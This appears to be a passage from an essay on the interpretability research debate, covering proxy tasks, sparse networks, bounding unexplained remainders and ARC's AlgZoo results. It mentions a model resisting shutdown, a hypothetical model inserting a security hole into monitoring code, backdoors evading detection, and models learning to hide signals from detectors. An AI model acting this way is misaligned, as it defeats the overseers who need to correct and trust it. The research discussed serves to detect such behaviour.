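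A related disagreement is over whether to study very small networks. The team is wary of them because researchers may study quirks that larger models don't share. *The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* points out that basic science has almost never started with the most complicated object available, and that Mendel studied heredity in peas. The comparison is encouraging, but peas were a good choice because other organisms inherit traits in much the same way, and nobody yet knows how far small and large networks share their mechanisms.

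### What a score selects for

Another objection is that task scores can gradually change what a field studies. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen metric. Pragmatic researchers say they care about both. But the metric is easier to read, so a project that improves it will continue, while one that only teaches people about the model may not. Studying activations also takes more work than rewording a prompt, yet the results are compared directly on the same metric.

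Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, announced in May 2026, which translates Claude's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe something the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh thinks the method therefore fails as a way of understanding the model, and perhaps eventually as a way of making it safer.

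Nanda's team had already answered part of this objection. A proxy task can test understanding directly, for instance by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The team also says that a project that contributes understanding has less need to beat simpler methods. But it expects most contributions to safety to be methods, and it considers it crucial to compare those with simpler ones. Yogesh's worry therefore applies to much, but not all, of the work the team recommends. The Sonnet experiment, for example, changed a score but also showed why the original score was wrong.

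### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's sparse transformer work, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after the team's announcement. Gao compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer who prints out a few values gets little information and can easily misread it. If she uses a debugger to inspect the program as it runs, she may discover several false assumptions at once. Similarly, a model's behaviour may not show whether it is scheming against its developers, but an account of its mechanism might.

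He also argues that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. A commenter on the post added that simple detectors may have less potential, because developers who use them to improve a model can also teach it to hide the signal that the detectors measure.

Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. One test is to replace a feature's real activations with those that a written explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. Another is causal scrubbing. The strongest tests he can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers must use weaker ones for now. He still sees rapid progress. The circuit for choosing a name contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while sparse networks perform tasks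 of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained the sparse networks to be interpretable.

Gao also accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but thinks the benefits would justify the attempt. One critic replied in the comments that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model made the answer wrong.

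### Showing that a danger is there, or that it isn't

That criticism matters more for some claims than for others. One well-supported partial explanation is enough to show that a network contains a certain mechanism. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones, they found good evidence of an intermediate step, although most of the network remained unexplained.

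To show that a network contains no dangerous mechanism, an explanation has to cover everything that could matter. Suppose an engineer explains the 20-detector alarm with a threshold rule that is right for all but one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. The rule is more than 99.9999 per cent accurate, but the exception could be a backdoor that keeps the alarm silent during a fire.

Nanda discussed this problem with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Wiblin suggested that even if people understood 90 per cent of a model, deception could be in the other 10 per cent, or in the last 1 per cent. Nanda doesn't think interpretability, or any other field of safety research, can make people confident that a model isn't deceptive. But he thinks finding deceptive models fairly reliably would still be extremely helpful as one safeguard among several.

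The same problem arises when developers try to delete knowledge. Nanda described an experiment in which researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit had affected something the model uses to answer related questions. But later work suggested that the edit had overridden the original fact without removing it. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might answer "Rome". This matters to a company that wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a model before releasing its weights, because outsiders may be able to recover knowledge that was only suppressed.

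The day after the team's announcement, Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that completely reverse-engineering a model to rule out deception was a narrow goal. He would rather investigate suspicious behaviour when it occurs. For example, if a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, people need to know whether it was confused or had a worse reason. A partial explanation could answer that question, but people would learn little from it about what else the model might do.

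### Leaving a remainder unexplained

A partial explanation could still rule out a danger if someone proved a limit on the effect of everything it leaves out. Suppose a network controls a door, and unlocks it when a score is above 10. For any input *x*, we can write

score(*x*) = *e*(*x*) + *r*(*x*)

where *e*(*x*) is the part of the score that the explanation covers and *r*(*x*) is the remainder. If *e*(*x*) is never more than 6 for a stranger, and *r*(*x*) is never more than 3, the total is at most 9 and the door stays locked. Nobody needs to know how the remainder works.

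The limit has to hold for every stranger. If the remainder were 1,000 for one stranger in a million and zero for the rest, it would average only 0.001, but that one stranger would get in. Researchers report reconstruction errors for features as averages, which can't rule out a rare trigger. Google DeepMind's team says it is comfortable with strategies that either ignore or bound the messier parts of a network. Ignoring those parts is often fine when researchers are looking for a mechanism, but only bounding them can help show that a mechanism is absent.

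Compact proofs provide bounds of this kind for tiny networks, but nobody appears to have produced a useful one for a large language model. Engineers could instead impose a limit, such as capping the remainder at 3, although this might make the network perform worse. The danger is also much harder to define in a language model than in a door, since no single score represents deception.

Estimating the probability of a failure is a less demanding aim. If a model behaves well in a million randomly chosen tests, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than three times in a million. That rate still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and the estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the tests. An estimate based on the network's structure could in principle detect rarer failures than sampling does.

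### How far each side had got by late 2026

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 in response to this debate, shows how hard such estimates are. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
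| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, including surprise in the explanation itself, is no greater than the number of bits of selection training needed to find the network. The explanation of the smallest network in the table contains about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough to meet this standard.

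Part of the 432-parameter network is easy to follow. Two of its 16 hidden units, *a* and *b*, start at zero and change roughly as follows whenever the network reads a number *x*:

- new *a* = max(0, *a* + *b*)
- new *b* = max(0, *x* − *a* − *b*)

If the list begins 3, 5, 2, the pair (*a*, *b*) becomes (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The sum of *a* and *b* is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far has been negative. ARC found similar descriptions for three more units, but most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. The descriptions are also approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how the errors affect the answer. ARC could not use the descriptions to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

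In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as "remarkably challenging" to interpret fully, and proposed matching random sampling as an intermediate target. GPT-2 small has nearly 290,000 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network.

The pragmatists had more successes on large models, including the Sonnet experiment and the explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown. But in these cases researchers already knew which behaviour to look for. The results don't show how often the same methods would miss something, or whether they will work on more capable models.

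*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, proposes a third approach, which is to train AI assistants to interpret other models. In one such system, an encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts. A decoder, which receives only this list, predicts the model's behaviour and answers people's questions. The hope is that the assistant will learn far more about the model than a person could, and that people can test its answers. This could make it much easier to find mechanisms, but it is less promising for ruling them out, because the assistant might never learn about a trigger that doesn't occur in its training data.

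### Testing an explanation and choosing a topic

People in this dispute often conflate the claim that usefulness is the right test of an explanation with the claim that it is the right guide to what to study next. Nanda's team learned more about sparse autoencoders from practical tasks than from reconstruction error. This is a good reason to test explanations on tasks, but it doesn't show that tasks should determine which explanations people look for. Lindsey's team accepts tasks as a final check but mostly chooses its topics out of curiosity.

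Nanda distinguishes insights that are true from insights that are useful, and wants research to produce both. A false explanation can succeed on a task, as Jacovi and Goldberg's display of marked words does. A correct prediction about an altered network is therefore better evidence that an explanation is true than success on a task, even if the prediction has no practical value.

The second claim depends partly on how much time is left before AGI. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. Someone who expects AGI much later has more reason to work on basic questions. The claim is also about what one more researcher should do, so someone who accepts it can still want a minority of researchers to pursue full understanding.

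I think the best reason to keep that minority is the need to rule out dangers. Researchers can measure how often an auditing method finds behaviour they have planted in a model, but a perfect score wouldn't show that the method could find a kind of behaviour nobody had thought to plant. Work on that problem may do badly on every near-term task and still be necessary for anyone who wants a guarantee. It may also fail, and developers would then have to decide whether to use powerful models without a guarantee.
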